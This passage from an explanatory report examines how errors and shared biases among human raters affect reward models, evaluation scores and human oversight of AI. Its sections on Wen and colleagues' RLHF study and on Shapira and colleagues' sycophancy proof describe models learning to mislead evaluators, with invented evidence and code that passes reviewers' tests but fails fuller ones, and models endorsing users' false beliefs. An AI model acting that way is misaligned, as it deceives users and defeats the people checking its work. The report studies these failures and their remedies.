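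Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's early work on summaries. Fifteen people had scored news summaries from 19 sources, including several AI models and human writers. T5 had the highest average score among the AI models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the human-written summaries. One reason may be that unusually severe raters had scored one of those two models.

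The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. They had to fit the model separately for each source of summaries. Scores from such a model have no natural zero, so scores from separate fits are comparable only if something links them. The model also measures each rater's severity only relative to the other raters. If all 15 were too generous to fluent summaries, the model's estimates of those summaries' quality would be too high.

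Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects people's scores in relation to a reward model. For each rater, the method fits a straight line that converts the reward model's score into the score she would give. The slope shows how strongly her scores respond to the reward model's, and the offset shows how high she tends to score overall. Raj then pulls each rater's slope and offset towards the group average, as a hierarchical model does with scores on a short test. The weight on her own estimate is:

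weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true values across raters, and V is the sampling variance of one rater's estimate. If τ² is 4 and V is 12, the rater's own estimate gets a quarter of the weight.

For 1,394 people in PRISM, the typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with individual lines and 23.3 with adjusted individual lines. The adjusted lines therefore reduced the error by 8.6% compared with one line for everybody. On PluriHarms the reduction was 9.7%, but the method made predictions worse for some reward models built on other base models.

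A manager can learn little from the improvement in PRISM about who judges answers well. Raj found that part of it remained after scrambling the reward model's scores, because knowing that someone tends to give high scores helps predict their next score. The correction also left the reward model's accuracy on pairs unchanged at 68.3%, because a line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher.

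### Changes over time

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test their idea that working conditions affect raters' judgements. They illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers. If raters make a fifth of all comparisons under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a soothing answer, the overall preference for that answer rises by 3 percentage points, however many labels the developer collects.

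Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it appears. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference labels, so the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

The audit looks for preferences that drift during a session, or that shift for many raters at once when something changes, such as the amount of distressing material. Such a pattern would support the hypothesis if it remained after allowing for changes in topic, instructions and AI model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet reported a test on raters, and testing their most direct prediction requires records that only developers and their contractors hold. The audit would also miss a steady bias that was present from the first day,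 because such a bias would cause no drift.

### When there may be no right answer

Methods that estimate accuracy assume that each question has a correct answer. Questions of taste have no correct answer, so being "at chance" on them has no meaning, and a critic could say that d′ is the wrong measure for most preference labels.

According to Coyne, whether the objection applies depends on why the rater's judgement should count. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to examine. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to settle a question because they represent the public. The examples below are Coyne's, and the last column follows from the definition of d′.

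| Role | Example | What makes a label right | What a manager can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | The designers would choose it | d′ against the designers' labels |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | The medical facts | d′ against known answers |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a song? | The community's opinion | How well raters predict a survey of that community |
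| Authority | Should the chatbot say who won a disputed election? | No independent standard | Consistency, and whether the raters are representative |

If raters supply evidence about a community simply by belonging to it, their own opinions cannot be wrong either, and only the measures in the last row apply. The election example also mixes the roles, because who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks whether a chatbot should take a stance calls for democratic input.

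Raters often do not know whose standards to apply. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but the instructions did not specify whether to judge this by the company's standards, the public's or their own. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why raters often disagree.

Huang and colleagues' model can treat a difference in taste as an error, even though they say its "true preference" is a statistical summary of conflicting labels and does not force a single objectively correct answer. Suppose 70% of raters always prefer brisk answers and 30% always prefer warm ones. Dawid–Skene will score the second group as wrong every time and count its votes for a warm answer as evidence that the brisk one is better. That would be sensible if the raters were detecting false statements, but it defeats the purpose if they are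 supposed to represent the public.

Sometimes a single rater finds more than one answer reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or when a term such as "toxic" is vague. Suppose half the raters are sure one comment is toxic and half are sure it is not, while everyone thinks a second comment could reasonably go either way. If raters must answer yes or no, both comments may split the votes evenly. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot reveal the difference unless the task includes a rule for what raters should do when several answers seem reasonable, such as choosing "maybe".

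Their remedy is to let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. They compared eight AI models as judges on 11 rating tasks, scoring each model by how close it came to the sets of answers that people found reasonable. Choosing a judge by the usual forced-choice method could lead to one that performed as much as 30% worse than the best. On toxicity, forced choice ranked the best-scoring model seventh of the eight, though the comparison does not show which model was right about toxicity.

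The same idea can make d′ usable for some items. Suppose 40% of the items in a test have two reasonable answers, but the key accepts only one, chosen arbitrarily. A perfect rater will get the other 60% right and, on average, half of the ambiguous items by luck, for a score of 80%. The tester could avoid penalising her by calculating d′ only from items on which experts accept a single answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue instead that, even on a question of taste, the person who gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 has no stable opinion to represent. A richer statistical model, which critics might propose to absorb such noise, cannot recover a preference that a person never had, they argue. They agree that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth using, but they object to treating all variation as weak preference because some of it reflects wording or order.

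Coyne recommends splitting broad ratings into separate questions, and choosing and checking raters differently for each. For a medical answer, a developer could test raters' d′ on the dosage and check only their consistency on the bedside manner. Someone must then decide how much each part counts. Coyne accepts that this is unresolved, but points out that combining everything into a single reward already involves the same decision implicitly.

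## What reward models and evaluation scores inherit from rater errors

Rater errors get into the labels used to train reward models and into evaluation scores. Random mistakes largely cancel out as a developer collects more labels. But when most raters make the same mistake, the reward model learns it as if it were part of quality, and training on more labels reinforces the mistake.

### Random errors

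Suppose a rater would follow the Bradley–Terry model, except that she records the wrong choice at random on a share ε of pairs. The probability that her label favours output A is then:

P(label favours A) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function from that model, and r_A − r_B is the true reward gap. The formula also covers a rater who judges some pairs carefully and tosses a coin for the rest, which is how Liu and colleagues model careless work. A coin toss picks the wrong answer half the time, so if she tosses for 80% of pairs, ε is 0.4.

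As long as ε is below 0.5, the rater's labels favour the better output more often than not, and a reward model trained on enough of them will learn the right order. But it will underestimate the gaps between outputs. For near-tied outputs, the fitted gap is 1 − 2ε times the true one.

Rater errors also reduce the information in each label. For near-tied pairs, they multiply it by (1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.4 that is 1/25, so a developer needs 25 times as many labels to estimate the gap equally well. The loss is greater for clearer pairs. If error-free raters would choose the better output 88% of the time, a label at ε = 0.4 carries about 1/58 as much information as an error-free label.

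Reward models trained on corrupted labels behave roughly as this predicts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced varying shares of the training labels with random ones. On one benchmark, accuracy was 80% with a quarter of the labels random, 72% with three-quarters random, and 53%, close to chance, with all of them random.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preferences between chatbot answers. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap for a small reward model, and flipping 33% halved it for a larger one. The formula predicts 25% for near-tied pairs. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on pairs by only 0.9 percentage points.

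Wu concludes that measuring a reward model's accuracy misses the damage done by flipped labels. Part of that damage is only a change in the scale of the rewards, which a developer can undo by multiplying them. But the flipped labels also made the reward models worse at choosing the best of up to 64 answers, and with 50% of labels flipped, their choices were no better than random. Wu judged these choices with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures agreement with that model rather than answer quality.

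The reward model trained with 50% of its labels flipped still produced scores that correlated with answer length (0.39). Random labels contain no information about length, so this correlation must have another source, such as the network's state before training. When labels are very noisy, a reward model's scores may therefore reflect biases that didn't come from the raters.

Some training methods reward single outputs instead of using comparisons. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when the check that approves or rejects each output makes mistakes. Whether the model improves depends on the check's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, known as Youden's index. If the index is positive, the model improves and errors only slow it down. An index of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse.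 Rad and colleagues confirmed this pattern by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python programs.

### Shared bias

The analysis by Rad and colleagues assumes that every flawed output has the same chance of approval. This assumption fails when raters share a bias, because they are more likely to approve outputs with some flaws than with others.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.5 on the reward scale, but B is longer, and raters treat the extra length as worth 1. The raters will choose B 62% of the time. The table shows how often the majority chooses the better answer, both for these raters and for raters who have no such bias but whose labels flip at random with ε = 0.4.

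| Labels on the pair | Random errors | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 38% |
| 11 | 57% | 20% |
| 101 | 69% | under 1% |
| 1,001 | 94% | practically never |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect reward models to learn any bias that working conditions cause in raters, and so to give higher rewards to the wording that strained raters prefer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief. If the labels favour agreeing with the user, the reward model gives agreement a higher average reward, even if the model is perfectly flexible and has unlimited labels.

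The bias that matters in the proof is the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer over the correcting one. This average can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs and 2% of the time on a tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are slightly negative. A few corrections that raters strongly prefer can therefore outweigh many weak preferences for agreement.

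Reinforcement learning then makes highly rewarded answers more likely. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β sets how strongly training pushes towards high rewards, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

For example, suppose 50% of a model's outputs are sound, 47.5% are plainly flawed and 2.5% are flawed but polished. Raters approve 80% of the sound outputs, 20% of the plainly flawed ones and 90% of the polished ones. Youden's index is a healthy 0.57. If each output's reward is its chance of approval, training has these effects:

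| Training pressure (β) | Sound | Plainly flawed | Flawed but polished | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 52% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.2% | 12% | 81% |
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 85% |
| 50 | 12% | 0% | 88% | 89% |

At first, training removes obvious flaws and the model improves. Further training replaces sound outputs with flawed but polished ones, and the approval rate keeps rising. A developer who watches only that rate will not notice when the model starts to get worse.

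Shapira and colleagues looked for this kind of reward in public reward models. For each question that contained a user's false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on 30–40% of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made endorsement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

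The experiment does not show that raters caused the problem, since a reward model may also favour a false answer because it lacks the relevant information. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters contribute most when they judge answers to their own questions, because they may hold the misconception they are asking about. If so, a thumbs-up from the user who asked the question would be riskier training data than a label from an independent rater.

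### Weighting labels by confidence

Giving more weight to labels that raters are sure of reduces noise only if raters are more often right when they are sure. Metacognitive sensitivity measures this tendency.

For near-tied pairs, the value of a set of labels, counted in error-free labels, is:

value = [Σ w(1 − 2ε)]² / Σ w²

The best weight w for a label is proportional to 1 − 2ε, where ε is the label's error rate. Raters A and D from earlier were each right on 140 of 200 verdicts. Each was sure of 102 verdicts, of which A got 82 right and D got 76. The table treats their verdicts as preference labels and adds a third rater who is right 70% of the time whether or not she is sure.

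| Rater | All labels weighted equally | Sure labels only | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| D | 32 | 25 | 34 |
| Uninformative confidence | 32 | 16 | 32 |

Discarding the unsure labels helps with Rater A but hurts with the other two. Rater D's confidence is somewhat informative, but not enough to justify discarding half her labels.

Calibration also matters when a developer combines labels from several raters. Suppose the developer calculates each label's weight from the rater's stated confidence, treating it as the rater's accuracy. Rater A reports 90% confidence when she is sure and 50% when she is not, so her unsure labels get no weight and her 200 labels are worth 38. If the developer adds 200 labels from Omar, who guesses but always reports 80% confidence, the total value falls to 18. Adding labels from Nora, who also guesses but reports 50% confidence, would not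 lower the total, because her labels would get zero weight.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled pairs from HH-RLHF, and a larger model was then trained on the labels. In one set-up, training on the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about gave a score of 71.3 on the paper's "gold reward accuracy" measure, compared with 63.2 for training on all of its labels and 61.8 for training on human labels. In another, the scores were 67.7, 65.9 and 64.4. The small model's confidence was evidently useful for selecting labels, but this is little evidence that human raters' confidence would be useful too.

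Asking raters to justify their choices is not a good substitute for measuring their confidence. Wu asked 50 people to choose between chatbot answers and explain their choices, but sometimes secretly swapped the answers, so that people were asked to explain the one they had rejected. Participants did not notice 91% of the swaps. One person chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star but, when shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". Wu takes this as a sign that labels are unstable, but people made their original choices before the swaps, and those choices may have been sound. The experiment is better evidence that a sensible explanation does not show that a rater had a good reason for their choice.

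### Corrections during training

A noise-robust loss tries to undo random flips while the model trains. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for direct preference optimisation:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss from clean labels. At ε = 0.4, the formula counts each label three times as given and subtracts it twice in reverse. This restores the size of the reward gaps, but it increases the effect of each mistaken label and doesn't recover the lost information. At ε = 0.5, the formula divides by zero. The guide suggests that error rates of 5–20% cover most real data, but Liu and colleagues cite research that found rates above 20% in many datasets.

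Correcting for random label errors makes the bias worse if raters share one. When 62% of labels favour the longer but worse answer and the developer assumes that 20% of labels are random flips, the corrected estimate is that 70% of error-free raters would choose the longer answer.

A single error rate is also unrealistic, because raters make more mistakes on hard pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each pair's label is flipped, using the length of the answers and the reward gap between them. The method alternates between updating these estimates and updating the language model. Because the reward gap comes from the model being trained, the method may treat a correct label favouring a short answer as a probable mistake if the model has already learned to favour long answers.

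*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collects labels marking which of two preferences is stronger and uses them to set how large the reward gaps should be. The method's win rate fell as the researchers flipped more of these labels uniformly at random, but the method was robust when they made flips more likely for preferences of similar strength.

This seems to conflict with Wu's finding that errors on close pairs do the most harm, but Wu's test resembles a consistent bias on close pairs more than ordinary uncertainty. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group, whereas a rater who cannot decide between two answers will still get about half of such pairs right.

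Models that estimate each rater's reliability can improve on a single correction applied to everyone. Suppose half of 200 labels come from people who are right 90% of the time and half from people who guess. The labels are equivalent to 32 error-free ones if the developer weights them equally, and to 64 if she can identify the guessers and give their labels zero weight. The gain from Dawid–Skene weights described earlier shows that weighting raters by reliability can help in practice, but it doesn't protect against bias that raters share.

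Ghafouri and colleagues suggest removing or down-weighting raters who are inconsistent and items whose labels change with the wording of the question. They warn that removal also discards good labels, so they recommend it mainly when the problems are confined to identifiable raters or items. They also propose revising confusing instructions and collecting the labels again, which is slower but can remove a cause of error that weighting cannot.

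Of these remedies, only the one from Shapira and colleagues directly targets a shared bias. They subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making such endorsements more common than they were in the original model. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but have not tested how well it preserves the model's other abilities. The developer must also know which bias to look for and have a reliable way to detect it. Length is easy to detect, but detecting a persuasive wrong argument is about as hard as judging the answer itself.

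### People judging a model before and after RLHF

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on imperfect rewards makes people worse at judging its work. On two tasks with known answers, people evaluated outputs from the same model before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, recruited through Upwork, were all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. Each task used 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question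 twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output.

The reading experiment used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the problem's two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

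| Reward used in training | Wrong approvals, before and after | All wrong verdicts, before and after | Change in approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely improved, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

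The evaluators were still making an effort after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on reading questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds instead of 540). The trained reading model invented or selected more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One of its programs passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program, which evaluators had rejected, passed 58.3% of the full set.

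#### Sensitivity or threshold?

To tell whether evaluators lost sensitivity or just became more willing to approve, an analyst also needs to know how often they approved right answers. If a is the approval rate, e the error rate and p the share of outputs that are correct, then:

approval of right answers = ½ [1 + (a − e) / p]

In their text, Wen and colleagues report how much approval changed but not its level. Their figures for approval of wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they can't be combined exactly with the overall error rates.

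A rough estimate of sensitivity is still possible. When half the outputs are correct, the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones equals 1 − 2e, where e is the evaluators' error rate, whatever their threshold for approval. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination of the experiment by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, puts the share of correct answers with the general reward at about 52% before training and 50% after. The difference in approval rates therefore fell from about 18 points to 4, and d′ fell from roughly 0.5 to 0.1. The evaluators lost sensitivity and also became more inclined to approve answers. If about half the answers were also right with the task-specific reward, d′ fell below zero, meaning evaluators approved wrong answers more often than right ones.

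#### Confidence and payment

Evaluators rated the probability that each output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They gave 100% to more wrong answers to reading questions after the model was trained with RLHF. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in 75% ratings, perhaps because the evaluators knew that the programming problems were difficult.

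Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as true probabilities, because they designed the payments to discourage answers of 50%. When judging programs, evaluators who stated full confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who stated 75% earned $4 or $2. An evaluator who was 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 for stating full confidence and $3.20 for stating 75%. On reading questions, a right verdict earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, whatever the stated confidence. The stated levels are therefore a poor measure of how sure evaluators were, but the payments were the same before and after training, so they do not easily explain the increase in confident mistakes.

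#### Training on true correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximise true correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of incorrect outputs increased much less than in the main experiment. On reading questions, the model's arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. On programs, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. The reward used in the main experiment, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have made the model's mistakes more persuasive.

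#### The failed replication

Chandna and colleagues found that the code used to train the reading models cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only how convincing an argument sounded. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short.

Chandna and colleagues gave the general reward model and the language model the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer language model but without the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations, the task-specific reading experiment or the programming experiment.

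In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen's team argued that truncating long inputs is common outside the largest laboratories. They said they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The original paper doesn't mention the truncation or the missing passage, and describes its set-up as standard practice.

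The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has effects this large. The human results still stand, and they show what can happen when the reward rises with persuasiveness but does not fall for errors. A reward model trained by raters who judge only how an answer reads would have much the same flaw. The replication is encouraging because training is less likely to teach persuasion when the model can find the right answer and gets a higher reward for it.

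*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and on the same benchmark it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. The experiment measured what the model wrote and did not test whether people became worse at spotting its errors. Neither this experiment nor the replication shows how well people judge current frontier models.

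### Correcting evaluation scores

Rater errors also distort the scores that developers use to compare finished models. If raters flag flawed outputs at hit rate H and sound ones at false-alarm rate F, and a share θ of a model's outputs is sound, the share they approve is:

measured score = (1 − H) + (H − F) θ

The difference between two models' scores is therefore the true difference multiplied by (H − F). Rater A, who approves 70% of sound outputs (H) and 30% of unsound ones (F), would give a model with 90% sound outputs a score of 66% and one with 80% a score of 62%. Her errors shrink a 10-point lead to 4 points. Detecting the 4-point lead with 80% power takes about 2,250 outputs per model, compared with about 200 to detect the full 10-point lead with a perfect rater.

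Rearranging the formula gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured score + H − 1) / (H − F)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges, using human verdicts as the truth. They define sensitivity as the share of correct responses that the judge approves, which is 1 − F in this report's notation. To correct for human errors, an evaluator needs items with known answers instead of human verdicts.

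Lee and colleagues also show how uncertain the corrected score is. Its variance is approximately:

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − θ)² H(1 − H)/m₀ + θ² F(1 − F)/m₁] / (H − F)²

Here, s is the measured score, n is the number of rated outputs used to calculate it, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of flawed and sound known-answer items used to estimate H and F. The table assumes 1,000 rated outputs and 100 known-answer items of each kind.

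| H | F | Measured score, 90% sound | Measured score, 80% sound | Standard error after correcting the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 74% | 4 points |
| 70% | 30% | 66% | 62% | 11 points |
| 55% | 45% | 54% | 53% | 48 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | Undefined |

When raters perform at chance, H equals F and the correction divides by zero. No other formula can help, because every model then has a measured score of 1 − H, regardless of its quality. Just above chance, the correction can be computed but is useless in practice, because a small error in the estimated rates can make H − F negative and reverse the ranking of the models.

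Most of the uncertainty in the table's first three rows comes from the false-alarm rate, because most of the model's outputs are sound. An evaluator correcting such a score should therefore use more sound than flawed known-answer items, unlike one measuring d′. Lee and colleagues recommend first testing about ten items of each kind, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The correction still works when a new model produces a different share of sound outputs, but only if H and F stay the same. Training on human preferences can change them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell slightly. H − F was about 0.18 on the earlier model's answers, and dividing by that figure would have turned the rise in approval into an apparent gain of about 50 points in correctness. To avoid this error, evaluators have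 to measure H and F again on each new model's outputs, including its actual mistakes.

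## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Organisations that use an AI model's work usually need someone to find a few flawed outputs among many sound ones. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors, and they propose studying it with signal detection theory. They apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but a tester has to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and false alarms.

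Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In their framework, a reviewer can miss a flaw because the information that would reveal it is unavailable, or because she overlooks or misreads that information. She may also spot the flaw but lack the authority or practical means to stop the output. A high d′ is therefore necessary for good oversight but doesn't guarantee it.

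### Looking for 20 flaws in 1,000 outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them flawed, and the reviewer has a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold (c = 0). Her hit rate is Φ(0.5), or 69%, and her false-alarm rate is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. She catches about 14 of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags about 302 of the sound ones.

Only 4.4% of her flags are right. Her work has some value, since 0.9% of the outputs she approves are flawed, compared with 2% of the original batch. But somebody has to deal with 316 flags to get that improvement. To still catch 14 flaws and have half her flags be right, she would need a d′ of about 2.7. The teachers who checked an AI's scores for teaching videos had a d′ of about 1.13.

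Her manager could pass the 316 flagged outputs to a second reviewer with the same ability and reject only those that both flag. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, wrongful rejections fall from 302 to about 93, but the number of flaws caught also falls, from 14 to about 10.

### Where the threshold should be

The best threshold depends on how common flaws are and what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of outputs that are flawed, C_M the cost of a wrong approval (a miss) and C_F the cost of a wrongful flag. Given evidence x, the reviewer should flag an output if approving it has the higher expected cost:

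P(flawed | x) × C_M > P(sound | x) × C_F

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as:

f(x | flawed) / f(x | sound) > [(1 − p) / p] × [C_F / C_M]

At the threshold the two sides are equal and the left side is β, so the right side gives its best value, written β*. The formula in Peh and colleagues is slightly more general, because it adds the value of a right approval to C_F and the value of a caught flaw to C_M. Since the logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′, the best criterion is:

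c* = ln(β*) / d′

If 2% of outputs are flawed and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β* is 49 and the best c for a reviewer with a d′ of 1 is 3.9. At that threshold she flags about one output in 80,000, so she would do almost as well by approving everything. An output whose evidence lies two standard deviations beyond the neutral threshold looks very suspicious to her, but it has only a 13% chance of being flawed.

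The table shows what happens at the best threshold when wrong approvals cost more than wrongful flags.

| Cost of a wrong approval, relative to a wrongful flag | Flaws caught of 20, d′ = 1 | Sound outputs flagged of 980, d′ = 1 | Flaws caught, d′ = 2 | Sound outputs flagged, d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 18 | 12 | 36 |
| 49 | 14 | 302 | 17 | 155 |
| 200 | 19 | 801 | 19 | 376 |

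The neutral threshold is best only when a wrong approval is 49 times as harmful as a wrongful flag. If it is less than about 22 times as harmful, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 and a neutral threshold does more harm than good, because her 302 wrongful flags outweigh the 14 flaws she catches.

Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance on AI as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. By this standard, Ana's habit of approving everything might have been reasonable. Of the outputs she reviewed, 5% were flawed. At that rate, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 who considered missing a flaw and rejecting a good output equally bad should approve nearly everything. If her employer considers a missed flaw far worse, it should tell her so. Gaube and colleagues warn that employers often do the opposite by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance.

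A manager also can't assume that a reviewer's threshold for flagging outputs will be the same at work as on a test. If half the test items are flawed but only 2% of real outputs are, a sensible reviewer will flag less readily at work. Her d′ is more likely to stay the same, provided the flaws are similar.

### Deferring to a model that is usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two experiments, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, for as long as they liked before answering again. When the researchers had asked the model the same questions directly, it had answered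 exactly three of each person's four correctly.

| | Before the conversation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 55% | 71% |
| Probability they gave to the model's answer | 53% | 81% |

The conversations helped, but participants would have done better still by always accepting the model's direct answer, which would have scored 75%. The difference was statistically significant. The 81% comes from averaging log-odds, which gives extra weight to people who are nearly certain, so a figure above the model's 75% accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that participants trusted the model too much. For example, the ordinary average of 50% and 99% is 74.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives 91%.

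Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, a hit rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 0.6. Participants therefore had some ability to spot the model's mistakes and leaned towards accepting its answers.

These figures are rough because the model sometimes changed its answer. In 20 of the 72 successes, its output supported the right answer during the conversation, so participants may have followed it. In another 40, participants found contradictions in its output or combined pieces of information to work out the answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

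With a d′ of 0.6, participants could hardly have been more accurate than the model. When a quarter of the answers are wrong, accepting every answer gives an accuracy of 75%. The best policy at that d′ is to reject about 3% of all answers, which raises accuracy only to 75.3%. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 could reach 87%. The participants' threshold was too strict to maximize accuracy, but it would have been about right if accepting a wrong answer were twice as bad as rejecting a right one.

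The same reasoning may explain the results of a review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it usually beat both when the people were better.

#### Arguments for both answers

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which made them less inclined to adopt its preferred answer. They answered 73% of questions correctly, compared with 69% for the others. This difference was not significant, but they did better than the others on questions the model got wrong and not clearly worse on those it got right.

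That pattern would suggest higher sensitivity, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. In the planned analysis, how far the arguments moved people did not differ reliably between right and wrong answers. The result could therefore be partly or wholly a shift in threshold.

The arguments also worsened participants' Brier scores, 0.376 compared with 0.329. These values make sense only if the score adds the squared errors for both options, so that answering 50% every time scores 0.5. If the score counted the error for only one option, people who were right 69% of the time would score only 0.31 even if they were certain of every answer, so 0.329 would be implausibly high. With both errors added, giving the model's answer a 75% probability every time would score 0.375, almost the same as the group that read both arguments.

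Recchia and colleagues attribute the other group's better score to greater trust in a model that was usually right. A less accurate model could have reversed the result. Raters can therefore get a good Brier score while deferring to the model and checking very little.

#### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they gave an initial probability, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

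| Group | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| GPT-4's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| No AI (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |

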